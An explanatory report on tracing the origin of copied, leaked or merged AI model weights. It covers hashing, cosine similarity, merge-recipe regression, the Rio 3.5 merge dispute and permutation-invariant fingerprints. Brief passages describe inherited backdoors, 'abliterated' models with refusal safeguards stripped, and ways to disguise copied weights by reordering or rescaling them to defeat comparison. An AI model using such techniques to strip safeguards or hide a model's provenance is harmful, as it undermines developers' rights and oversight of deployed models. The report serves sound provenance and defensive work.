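# Identifying who made copied, leaked or unregistered AI model weights

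## What does it mean to identify who made a set of weights?

Attributing a set of AI model weights means working out which model they come from and who trained that model. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as "billions of numerical parameters". They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run the model, copy it, alter it or post it under another name. Many developers release the files deliberately. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever its licence says and whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. According to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing such models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and more than 60% of the models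 there have no declared parent model.

A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Its creator is the person or organisation that trained it, who may have no connection to whoever uploaded it, leaked it or gave it its current name.

### What the file holds

A weights file is mostly raw numbers. In safetensors, a common format that Hugging Face maintains, the file opens with a short header listing the label, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers (a "tensor"), and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes only one place for a maker's name, an optional map of free text.

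GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own machines, has more room for names, with standard fields for author, organisation and licence. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, recommends these fields but requires only those that concern the model's architecture and the layout of the data. The names are plain text, and one command can change them. Debian's manual page *gguf-new-metadata* (2025) documents a tool that copies a GGUF file while renaming the model or deleting any field the user picks. Even honest uploaders leave some of this information out. In *Authorship Metadata support added to converter script*, mofosyne, a developer who worked on the GGUF conversion script, reported finding no consistent way to collect author names and organisations from the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face.

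A name in the header is therefore weak evidence of who made the weights, because anyone with a copy of the file can change it. A cryptographic signature would be better in one respect, since it shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes. But it doesn't show that the key-holder trained the model, and a thief can remove the signature or sign the stolen weights with a new key.

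The remaining evidence is the numbers themselves. They don't include a developer's name, but separate training runs produce different numbers, and a lightly altered copy keeps most of what it started with. A natural fingerprint is a measurable trait that nobody planted and that altered copies tend to keep. An implanted fingerprint is a secret behaviour or weight pattern that the creator adds before release to recognise copies later. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), calls the two kinds "intrinsic" and "invasive". A natural fingerprint can link one model to another, but linking a model to a person or company takes evidence from outside the file.

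### How models change after release

People usually modify the models they download. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually as a weighted average. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model takes less memory, and pruning removes weights that contribute little. Each of these methods produces a derivative, which is a model made by changing another model's weights. A derivative's lineage is the chain of models it came from. Lineages quickly become complicated because people merge fine-tuned models and then fine-tune the results.

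A model isn't derived from another just because they share a design. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, had annotators count a model as derived only if it reused another model's weights, regardless of shared architecture or code. OpenLLaMA, for example, has weight arrays of the same shapes as those of Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. Bin Adil and Aamir keep it in their reference database as a deliberately hard case.

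Distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs, also falls outside the definition because it copies behaviour but no weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) treat ancestry of weights and similarity of behaviour as different things, and their weight comparison told distilled models apart from real descendants. A developer whose model a rival has distilled may have a genuine grievance, but comparing weights will not reveal the distillation.

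### Five questions in one

"Whose model is this?" combines at least five questions, and it is easy to prove the answer to one and report it as the answer to another. Suppose a file called Nightjar appears online and a company says the file is its own model, Heron. Nightjar is the suspect model and Heron is the candidate source.

The easiest check is whether two weight files are identical. This can be done by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from every byte of a file. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. A mismatch means very little, because editing the name in a file's header changes the hash without changing any of the weights. Hashing only the weights avoids this problem, but the hashes will still differ if one copy has been quantized, because quantization changes the numbers themselves.

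The next question is descent, meaning whether Nightjar's weights derive from Heron's. The evidence is a measured resemblance between the two sets of weights, or between the two models' behaviour, compared with the resemblance between unrelated models. Models can also be related to different degrees. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes models of independent origin, models in the same series, and models built on one shared base. This distinction matters to the company with the complaint because, if Nightjar and Heron are both fine-tunes of a third, public model, they may resemble each other strongly even though neither team used the other's work.

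Even when one model does come from the other, most similarity scores can't show which came first, because the distance from Nightjar to Heron is the same as the distance from Heron to Nightjar. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Witness Overlap* about much of the earlier work, which takes the source as known and tests only whether a suspect is related to it. Their method adds a third checkpoint from the same family. Separate fine-tunes of one parent tend to move away from it in largely unrelated directions, so the parent can be recognised as the model from which the others diverge. Dated records are the other sort of evidence, though an upload date shows only when somebody uploaded a file. If a company keeps a model private for a year, a leaked copy may have the earlier public date.

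Most people who ask who made a set of weights want to know who trained the earlier model. Even if Heron is the parent, comparing the two models cannot show that the company trained Heron. Evidence for that comes from training logs, intermediate checkpoints, the secret behind an implanted fingerprint, or a dated commitment to the model made before anyone else could have had it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) relies on such a commitment. When two parties both hold claims that check out, a judge can favor the earlier timestamp, because forging a watermark for a model requires having the model, and the forger gets it only after the owner has timestamped it. This fails if a thief registers an unreleased model before its creator does, since the thief then holds the earlier date. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs that a training run took place as described,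 but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge the computation prohibitive for runs with billions of parameters and trillions of data points.

The last question is who copied or leaked the weights. If every authorised holder received identical weights, the leaked file is the same whoever leaked it, so the evidence has to come from access logs, witnesses or a confession. If the creator gave each recipient a slightly different copy, the leaked one can be matched to its recipient. Casper and colleagues note that a watermark (their word for an identifying property of a model) can identify a single instance of a model as well as the model in general.

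Either of these questions can be answered without the other. An investigator can establish beyond reasonable doubt that one model's weights descend from another's without learning who copied them, and can learn from a confession who leaked the weights before anyone has compared them.

### How a checkpoint loses its creator's name

Xu and colleagues write that model weights can leak when insiders with access mishandle them or when outsiders attack. Their example is Miqu, a model uploaded anonymously in January 2024, which the chief executive of the French developer Mistral later confirmed was an internal Mistral model. Comparing weights requires both sets, so if the suspected source was never public, only its developer can run the test.

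Other weights lose their attribution when someone takes a public model, changes little or nothing and re-uploads it as new work. In 2024 the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit. Xu and colleagues report that the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model after public scrutiny. Both sets of weights were public, which is close to the best case for an investigator.

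An undeclared derivative is less clear-cut, since the new developer may have done a lot of work. In March 2026 Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, released the model Composer 2. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (Financial Express), a Cursor executive said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. Moonshot confirmed that it had authorised the use commercially, so nothing was stolen, and Cursor's co-founder called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss". Looking for a single creator of Composer 2 is probably a mistake. Anysphere trained that checkpoint and Moonshot trained the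 one beneath it, so a full answer should include both companies.

Finally, some checkpoints never had a name attached. The uploader may have wanted anonymity, or may not have entered the model in a registry, which is a record that links a model or its developer to a name, a date and other declared facts. With no accuser and no obvious candidate source, the investigator has to search among known models. Bin Adil and Aamir check suspects against 37 base models. A failure to match means only that the suspect resembles none of those 37, not that its uploader trained it from scratch.

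### Who wants to know

Developers want credit for their models and want people to follow their licences, which may forbid commercial use or require attribution. Xu and colleagues say it is not uncommon for third parties to make minimal changes to a released model and redistribute it in breach of such terms. A developer who can't trace the model has little recourse.

Users have a more practical worry about what their model may have inherited. A parent model can pass on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Somebody along the chain may also have removed the model's safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models altered to stop refusing requests. A developer also cannot recall a flawed open-weight release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, which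 ran on the company's own servers, but could not have pulled back its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. Somebody running a derivative who hears of a flaw in a base model needs to know whether the derivative descends from it, and for that purpose it hardly matters who trained the base.

Identifying who made a set of weights matters to authorities, who want a party they can hold responsible. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many hands and several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for harm. In the United States, House committees have investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. A July press release from the House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), lists the models' provenance and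 the ways companies repackage them among the subjects of the inquiry. In November the committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), which includes a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running" and finds that such models are already in wide use across the American economy and that "much of that use is hard to track".

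Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of provenance techniques, though they caution that developers may have used some without documenting them.

### Reading the weights or questioning the model

What an investigator can do depends heavily on their access to the model. With weight access, the investigator can read the model's parameters as well as run it and study its answers. With query access, the investigator can only send prompts and see what the model returns. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls these "white-box" and "black-box" auditing, and includes output probabilities, where the service supplies them, in what a black-box auditor may see.

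An investigator who has the weights is in a much stronger position than one who can only query the model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes a query-based method but reports that methods that read the parameters directly perform significantly better, because a model's parameters are stable and distinctive in a way that its answers are not.

Composer 2 shows how little evidence outsiders may have. The developer who connected it to Kimi had no weights to compare and relied on an internal model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5" in responses from Cursor's service, Financial Express reports. Cursor could have removed this leftover label as easily as anyone can edit a file header. The company's admission settled the matter. Anyone can examine a copied model that has been re-uploaded for download, but when a copy runs behind a company's product, outsiders see only what the company lets them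 see.

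## How are copied and merged weights matched to their source?

An unaltered copy is easy to identify by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, that two different files almost never share. To check whether Nightjar is Heron under another name, an investigator computes the hash of each model's weights and compares the two. The company that trained Heron can compute its hash on its own machines and publish only that, without sharing the weights.

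A hash of the whole model can identify only exact copies. If one weight out of seven billion changes in its last digit, the hash will be completely different. Hashing each tensor separately helps a little, because if someone retrains only the last few layers of a stolen model, the hashes of the other tensors still match. Full fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight, so no tensor is likely to match afterwards.

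Converting a file to another format also defeats hashing, even when the model behaves exactly as before. Two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, use different bit patterns for the same value. The number 1.5 is 3E00 in float16 and 3FC0 in bfloat16 (in hexadecimal). Conversion can also round values, because the two formats differ in precision and range. People often convert models for innocent reasons. Bin Adil and Aamir mention Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 that its makers published in bfloat16, although the parent is in float16. For Llama-type models, the usual converter to GGUF also reorders some rows of the attention weights, the part of the network that relates words to one another.

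### Measuring a near copy

For an altered copy, the investigator needs a measure that moves a little when the weights move a little. The usual choice is cosine similarity. Take the same tensor from each model and write it out as one long list of numbers. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares):

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

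The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other.

Separately trained models usually have a cosine near 0, even if they share a design. Training starts from random numbers, so a weight that is positive in one model is about equally likely to be positive or negative at the same position in the other. Over a long list of weights, the products of these pairs nearly cancel when added up. With half a million entries, chance typically produces a cosine of around 0.001. Fine-tuning changes the weights very little compared with their size. Bin Adil and Aamir take this from HuRef, an earlier method whose developers found that the direction of a base model's weights barely changes when someone trains it to follow instructions or match human preferences. Nous-Hermes is an extreme example, with a cosine of 0.9998 against Llama 2.

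Related and unrelated models score very far apart, which is why such a crude number works so well. The comparison requires both models to have tensors of the same shape, with the weights in the same order. Someone hiding a copy can shuffle that order without changing what the model does, and detecting such a copy takes other kinds of comparison.

### Checking a model from a sample

A model with seven billion parameters takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, so downloading every suspect model in full is tedious. The tool modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that size.

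The tool first uses the file's header to locate each tensor. Developers name their tensors differently, so it translates the names into a common set of roles, such as attention query weights. For each two-dimensional tensor, it then computes a seed, the starting value for a random-number generator, from a fixed number, the tensor's role and its layer. The seed determines which 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers the tool selects, a little over half a million numbers in all.

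The tool chooses which positions to sample without using the values of the weights, so any two models with matching shapes are sampled at identical positions. The cosine between the samples is therefore a good estimate of the cosine between the full tensors. If the tool picked new random positions for each model, it would be comparing unrelated weights, and the result would be meaningless. Hugging Face lets a program request selected parts of a file, so a scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. The stored fingerprint of one model is about 1.5 megabytes, and the tool's whole reference database of base models is 57 megabytes.

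Cosine similarity is one of four signals modelDNA compares. The others are how widely the weights spread in each layer, the small vectors that scale or shift a layer's values, and the singular values of each sampled matrix, which summarize the matrix and are harder to disguise. A simple statistical model combines the four into a probability. At 0.90 or above, the tool reports a relationship, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports only that the evidence is suggestive. When it can't compute a signal, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of a relationship.

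Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose publishers had documented the parentage themselves. They couldn't use Hugging Face's parent tags as the answer key because the tool is meant to check those tags. The scored test used 13 derivatives, including community fine-tunes, models further trained on code, official chat versions and one descendant of a merge. It also used 107 pairs of models from different families. All 13 derivatives scored above 0.90 with their true parent, which ranked first among eight candidates every time, and none of the 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold.

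The lowest score for a related pair was 0.943, for a version of Google's Gemma, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the band between 0.50 and 0.90 as empty, but the 0.660 score falls inside it, though the gap between related and unrelated pairs is still wide. They also excluded pairs that matched a model with the wrong parent from the right family, such as a fine-tune of Mistral's earlier 7B model paired with a later release, reasoning that such models really are related. The lack of false positives therefore shows only that the method didn't confuse one family with another, and 107 pairs is a small sample compared with the millions of models that exist.

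The modelDNA tool misses some derived models. SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, so its layers no longer line up with the original's. modelDNA returned "no match" and noted that the layer counts differed. It also gave no verdict on a copy in the GPTQ quantization format, which it doesn't unpack, although it still ranked the right parent first.

Matching works much better on quantized GGUF files. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on a copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 quantized to roughly four bits per weight. It read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file, converted the sampled blocks back into ordinary numbers and restored the attention rows to their original order. The copy scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

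Compressing weights to four bits or fewer introduces rounding errors about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune. The score still identifies the parent, but it no longer shows whether someone trained the model further before compressing it.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

A merged model has several parents and resembles all of them. People mostly merge fine-tunes of one shared base, and these already have cosine similarities of 0.99 or more with each other. A suspect model's closeness to three candidates therefore doesn't show whether it contains all three, or how much of each.

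Merged weights can be matched to their sources because merging is nearly linear. The simplest merge is an exact weighted average of the parents' weights, and other methods come close to one. "Slerp" moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, but the parents are close enough together that the two paths almost coincide. "Task arithmetic" adds up each parent's changes to the base model, which also gives a weighted average if the base is included in the average. Two popular methods, TIES and DARE, discard some of those changes. DARE discards them at random, while TIES discards those that conflict with the parents' overall direction. Their results match a weighted average only overall, with a lot of scatter around it.

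modelDNA samples the same positions in every model, so a merged model's sample combines its parents' samples in the same way that the merge combined their weights. These small fingerprints are therefore enough to recover the merge recipe without downloading the full weights.

A toy example with three weights shows why it is hard to recover each model's share of a merge. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), a fine-tuned parent is (1.1, 1.9, 3.2), and the suspect is (1.06, 1.94, 3.12), which is 60% parent and 40% base. The cosine between base and parent is 0.9986, so the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A blend with only 40% of the parent would be (1.04, 1.96, 3.08), and its cosine with the suspect is still 0.9999. The base dominates every list, and the shares show up only in small differences between them. The obvious approach is least squares, which picks the shares that minimize the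 total squared error, but Bin Adil and Aamir report that an ordinary least-squares fit on the raw weights gives noise.

Their remedy is to force the shares to add up to one. If the parent's share is *a*, the base's share has to be 1 − *a*:

suspect = (1 − *a*) × base + *a* × parent

Subtracting the base from both sides leaves

suspect − base = *a* × (parent − base)

Subtracting the base removes the large part that the models have in common and leaves a regression on differences from the base. In the example, the suspect differs from the base by (0.06, −0.06, 0.12) and the parent differs from it by (0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Multiplying these two differences entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.036. The squares of the parent's difference add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The least-squares share is the first sum divided by the second, 0.036 / 0.06 = 0.6, so the suspect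 is 60% parent and 40% base.

The procedure is the same with more parents, each of which contributes its own difference from the base. Separate training runs tend to change a model in nearly perpendicular directions, so the fit can separate the parents' contributions. If one parent is a fine-tune of another, or the two learned from overlapping data, their differences may point in almost the same direction. The fit can then attribute more to one parent and less to the other with little increase in error. modelDNA prints a warning when the correlation between the two differences exceeds 0.95.

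A fit always returns some set of shares, even for a model that nobody merged. The tool therefore also measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when the other candidates are added. This figure is close to 1 for an exact merge and around 0.4 for a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards. An ordinary fine-tune of one candidate still scores about 0.25, even though it has no second parent, because adding a candidate always improves a fit a little by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30, only about 0.05 above the score of an ordinary fine-tune.

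### Merges with published recipes

People who make merges sometimes post their exact settings, which can be used to check estimates of the mix. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two fine-tunes of Mistral's 7B model, and its creator varied the mix from layer to layer, with the attention weights following one curve and the rest of each layer following the opposite one. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered overall shares of 0.644 and 0.356 for the two parent models. Using both parents reduced the error by 78% compared with using the better parent alone, well above the threshold.

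The layer-by-layer result is more impressive. The recovered shares correlated with the published attention curve at 0.999 and with the opposite curve at 0.970. The visible miss in the opposite curve was at the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical. No method could recover a share there, because any mixture of the two would be nearly the same.

Monarch-7B is a DARE merge of three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit estimated these as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values, but the tool labelled the result "ambiguous". Two of the parents had changed the base in almost the same direction, with a correlation of 0.987, and DARE's random deletions had added scatter about as large as the changes themselves. The error fell by only 0.219, less than it can fall by chance for an ordinary fine-tune. A threshold low enough to detect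 Monarch would therefore also label some ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Because the tool's verdicts will be used in public disputes, missing a real merge seems better than reporting a false one.

AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. Given Monarch and two decoys as candidates, the fit correctly assigned a share of 1.000 to Monarch and practically nothing to the decoys. Bin Adil and Aamir also encountered a case where the true parent was missing from the candidates. The fit divided the shares among more distant ancestors and gave one grandparent 0.44, although nobody had mixed 44% of that model into AlphaMonarch. The number reflected what AlphaMonarch had inherited through the missing parent. The error check kept the tool from calling it a merge, but the shares alone looked as precise as the correct ones. This is a serious limitation in a dispute over a leak, where the true parent may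 be a private model.

### The Rio 3.5 case

In June 2026 the same arithmetic was at the center of a public dispute about a far larger model, the 397-billion-parameter Rio 3.5 Open 397B, released by Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, IplanRio. A third party's re-upload, Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, preserves the original description (the "model card"). There IplanRio presented the model as its own development and a competitor to the best models anywhere. It said it had post-trained the model from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, meaning that it had trained Qwen further to make it more useful. The card listed scores of 70.8 for Rio and 52.5 for Qwen on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of working in a computer's command line. According to The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026), the mayor publicly described Rio as an open model trained in the city with public funding over the past year,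 while a member of the team said the project had used no public money.

Nex-AGI, an AI lab at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, recognised the model as largely its own. It had earlier released Nex-N2-Pro, also post-trained from Qwen 3.5. On 14 June it set out its case in a public complaint thread on the code-hosting site GitHub. The opening post, which circulated as Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), describes Rio's weights as a direct merge of about 0.6 Nex and 0.4 Qwen, with no evidence that the city had trained anything.

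The city credited Qwen but not Nex, so Nex-AGI's further complaint that it had passed Rio off as an original model is not quite fair. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) finds that the model card listed Qwen as the base model by its second revision. IplanRio's president had also said that the company made the previous generation by modifying Qwen.

This affects which comparison is worth making. On the city's account and on Nex-AGI's, Rio descends from Qwen, so a high cosine between Rio and Qwen would fit either story. The two accounts part ways over the difference between them. If IplanRio had post-trained Qwen itself, Rio's changes to Qwen should point in a direction of their own, nearly perpendicular to Nex's. If Rio is a merge, then in every tensor

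Rio − Qwen = *a* × (Nex − Qwen)

with roughly the same share *a* throughout. Nex-AGI computed the share for each tensor, along with the cosine between the two differences. AkitaOnRails reproduces its figures:

| Part of the model | Share of Nex | Cosine between the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | about 0.986 |
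| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | about 0.984 |

The routed experts are specialised sub-networks, only a few of which the model uses at a time, and they hold 387 billion of its 397 billion parameters. Because they make up nearly the whole model, Nex's overall share is close to 0.57. Some accounts of the case give this share as 0.571, while others round it to 0.6, as in the headline "0.6 Nex, 0.4 Qwen". Every share in the table also rounds to 0.6.

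Nex-AGI's claim that every tensor has the same blend is true only to about one decimal place. Nex-AGI gave a margin of ±0.0016 on the figure for the experts, and the attention weights differ from that figure by about nine times that margin. Whoever made the merge may have used slightly different settings for different parts, or the weights may have changed afterwards.

The Context notes that in tensors this large, two unrelated directions would agree only to within about ±0.0001 by chance, so a cosine of 0.99 is thousands of standard deviations from the value expected by chance. This rules out IplanRio having arrived at weights like Nex's by training Qwen independently, but the city could still have done some training. With a cosine of 0.993, a part of Rio's difference from Qwen equal to about 12% of its length is perpendicular to Nex's direction. A small amount of further training could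 account for this part, but so could rounding, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers makes their rounding errors large compared with what is left. Nex-AGI's statement that it found no evidence of training is therefore safer than The Context's conclusion that Rio's weights "were merged, not trained".

The equation also doesn't show which model came first. It would hold equally well if somebody had made Nex by taking Qwen's weights and adding 1.75 times the difference between Rio's and Qwen's. That would be an odd thing to do, and Nex-AGI's other evidence suggests that Rio was made from Nex. Rio's service opened every conversation with a hidden instruction telling the model that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 times who it was. It gave its name as Nex in 95 answers (79%), mentioned Nex-AGI in 88, and never called itself Rio. It also repeated word for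 word a backstory that Nex-AGI had written for its own model.

On their own, these answers would be fairly weak evidence about the weights. AkitaOnRails notes that a model can pick up another model's name from contaminated training data. A model distilled from Nex's answers might also pick up Nex's name without containing any of Nex's weights. The weight comparison rules these out as full explanations, and the recited backstory makes it very unlikely that Nex came from Rio.

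According to AkitaOnRails, IplanRio issued a correction about an hour after the accusation, conceding the main point. The new card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5, followed by "On-Policy Distillation from a stronger model". In that kind of training, the stronger model guides the weaker one on answers the weaker one has produced. The city says staff mistakenly uploaded the merged base instead of the finished, distilled model. In the card, it apologises "profusely" and promises the correct file as soon as possible. The repository's history also shows that many of the original weight files were removed.

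IplanRio gave the press much the same explanation. According to *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026), the agency said that it chose merging because the method needs little computing power, that it had planned the distillation as a later step, and that an operational failure led it to publish test files early. It blamed human error for the missing credit to Nex.

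The mistaken upload may well have happened, and it would explain why Nex-AGI found no sign of training in the published file. But it can't explain the missing credit, because the finished model would also have descended from Nex, and the original model card named only Qwen. IplanRio separately attributed that omission to human error.

Nex-AGI's analysis covers the file that was public in mid-June and cannot show whether a distilled model exists. If the city provides one, the same regression can test its account. Training on top of the merge should leave Nex's share near 0.57 but lower the cosines well below 0.99, because the new changes would point in different directions. Running the benchmarks on the merged file would provide another check. If it reaches the original scores, those scores are not evidence that the city held back a better model.

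The merge itself was allowed, because Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen 3.5 both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. But AkitaOnRails reads that licence as requiring anyone who redistributes the result to include the licence text and keep existing notices of authorship. IplanRio had released Rio under the MIT licence without mentioning Nex. AkitaOnRails, who is not a lawyer, calls this a poorly attributed repackaging rather than plagiarism.

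A recovered recipe is good evidence of what went into a model but poor evidence of why. The Context treats the 40% of Qwen as a sign of intent, arguing that anyone who wanted the strongest model would have used pure Nex, so the Qwen must be there to make the result look different. That doesn't follow, because people also merge models in the hope of improving them. In *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*, tarruda, a user who compressed Rio for home use, prefers it to Nex in some respects, reporting that it thinks less for similar results and doesn't get stuck in loops, though tarruda admits this is one person's impression.

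Neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda reran the weight analysis, so the detailed figures come from an interested party, although the city has admitted the merge they describe. Others can still check the figures because copies, including the one from Manusagents, had spread before the city took down many of its files. Anyone who kept the hashes of the original files can confirm that a re-upload is the disputed checkpoint, then download Nex and Qwen and repeat the subtraction.

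## Can descent be shown after heavy retraining or disguise?

Rio was easy to compare with Nex and Qwen because all three had matrices of the same shapes, with the weights in the same order. Many derivatives are harder to compare. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed the direct cosine similarity between Meta's Llama 2 7B and several models made from it. Vicuna, an ordinary chat fine-tune, scored 0.999. Llemma, a mathematics model further trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or parts of words), scored 0.505, about half of Vicuna's score but still far above the near-zero cosine of unrelated models.

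Changing a model's shape lowers the score more. Sheared-LLaMA, a small model cut out of Llama 2 and then trained further, has matrices of different sizes from the original's, and it scored 0. Camelidae-8x7B, which turns Llama 2 into a mixture of experts (several specialised sub-networks in place of one), scored 0.02.

Wang and colleagues also rearranged some of the weights in a copy of Llama 2, without retraining it or changing its answers. The cosine fell to 0.386, so by this measure the disguised copy looked less like Llama 2 than Llemma did. *FNF* (2026) also warns that reordering and rescaling weights can hide a model from simple comparisons without affecting its outputs.

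### Same output, different numbers

A tiny network shows how this can happen. It has one input, *x*, two hidden units and one output. With input weights (1, 3) and output weights (2, 5), the hidden units hold *x* and 3*x*, and the output is 2*x* + 15*x* = 17*x*.

Swapping the two units changes the input weights to (3, 1) and the output weights to (5, 2), but the output is still 15*x* + 2*x* = 17*x*. The full list of weights, however, changes from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (3, 1, 5, 2). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding gives 3 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 26, and the squares of each list add up to 39, so the cosine is 26/39, or about 0.67. Real networks also apply a simple function to each unit's value before passing it on, but every unit gets the same function, so the swap still doesn't change the output.

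One layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units, far too many to try every possible ordering. It is easier to look for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under changes like this swap. In the example, the sum of the products is 1 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 17 in either order. Rescaling doesn't change the sum either. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 gives input weights (10, 3) and output weights (0.2, 5), and the sum is still 2 + 15 = 17.

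A single number would be a poor fingerprint, because input weights (1, 1) and output weights (10, 7) also give 17. A real layer has many inputs and outputs, and each input-output pair has its own sum. These sums form the matrix product W_out W_in, where W_in holds the input weights and W_out the output weights. For a layer of Llama 2 7B, this product has almost 17 million entries, and two unrelated models have practically no chance of having the same entries.

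*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out which kinds of rearrangement an investigator has to worry about in the usual design of language model. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which a normalisation step rescales. The paper shows that this step is compatible with reordering the numbers, flipping their signs or multiplying them by a constant, but generally not with anything more elaborate. Some rotations are also possible inside the attention part of a layer, where they cancel out. The analysis assumes that whoever disguises the model wants its attention scores to stay the same, which is reasonable if they copied it for its abilities.

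### Products of weight matrices

Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The model multiplies the hidden states by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, then compares the results. Leaving aside the adjustment for word position, the score for two tokens with hidden states *x* and *y* is

score = *x* Q Kᵀ *y*ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Only the product QKᵀ affects the score. If somebody rotates both matrices by the same rotation R, the product becomes QRRᵀKᵀ, and since RRᵀ cancels, it is still QKᵀ. The value matrix V and output matrix O, which carry information between tokens, form a similar product, VO.

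These products do change if somebody reorders the hidden state itself, because that shuffles their rows and columns. HuRef, a method from 2024, dealt with this by bringing in the embeddings, a table E with one row of numbers for each token the model knows. Its invariants have the form

E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ

A reordering P turns E into EP and QKᵀ into PᵀQKᵀP. In the product EQKᵀEᵀ, each P cancels with a Pᵀ, so the result, a table with a row and a column for each token, doesn't depend on how the model orders its hidden state. HuRef compares these tables by cosine similarity and can also turn them into images so that people can see the resemblance.

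HuRef works well on moderately altered models. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), it picked the right base model for all 48 derivatives tested. Deciding whether a model is related to any of the candidates is harder than choosing the best of a few, but HuRef did fairly well at that too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, HuRef recognised 92 of 98 related pairs and wrongly matched none of 672 unrelated ones.

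The method's result depends on which tokens go into E, which is a weakness in a dispute. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could choose tokens that make two independent models appear related, without changing either model. Someone other than the accuser should therefore choose the tokens, or the parties should fix the choice before anyone runs the test.

### Singular values

GhostSpec, the method Wang and colleagues propose, needs no tokens. It computes the singular values of the same products, QKᵀ and VO. Multiplying by a matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch by different amounts along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, listed from largest to smallest. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns changes only the rotations, so the singular values stay the same.

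Fine-tuning also leaves the largest singular values mostly alone. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that it mainly affects directions with small ones. GhostSpec therefore keeps only the leading values for each layer and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It then takes the mean squared difference between the two models' lists:

distance = average of (*sᵢ* − *tᵢ*)²

Here *sᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the *i*-th rescaled singular values of the two models. When one model has more layers than the other, GhostSpec pairs layers in order so as to minimize the total distance plus a penalty for skipped layers. It then converts the average distance into a similarity between 0 and 1.

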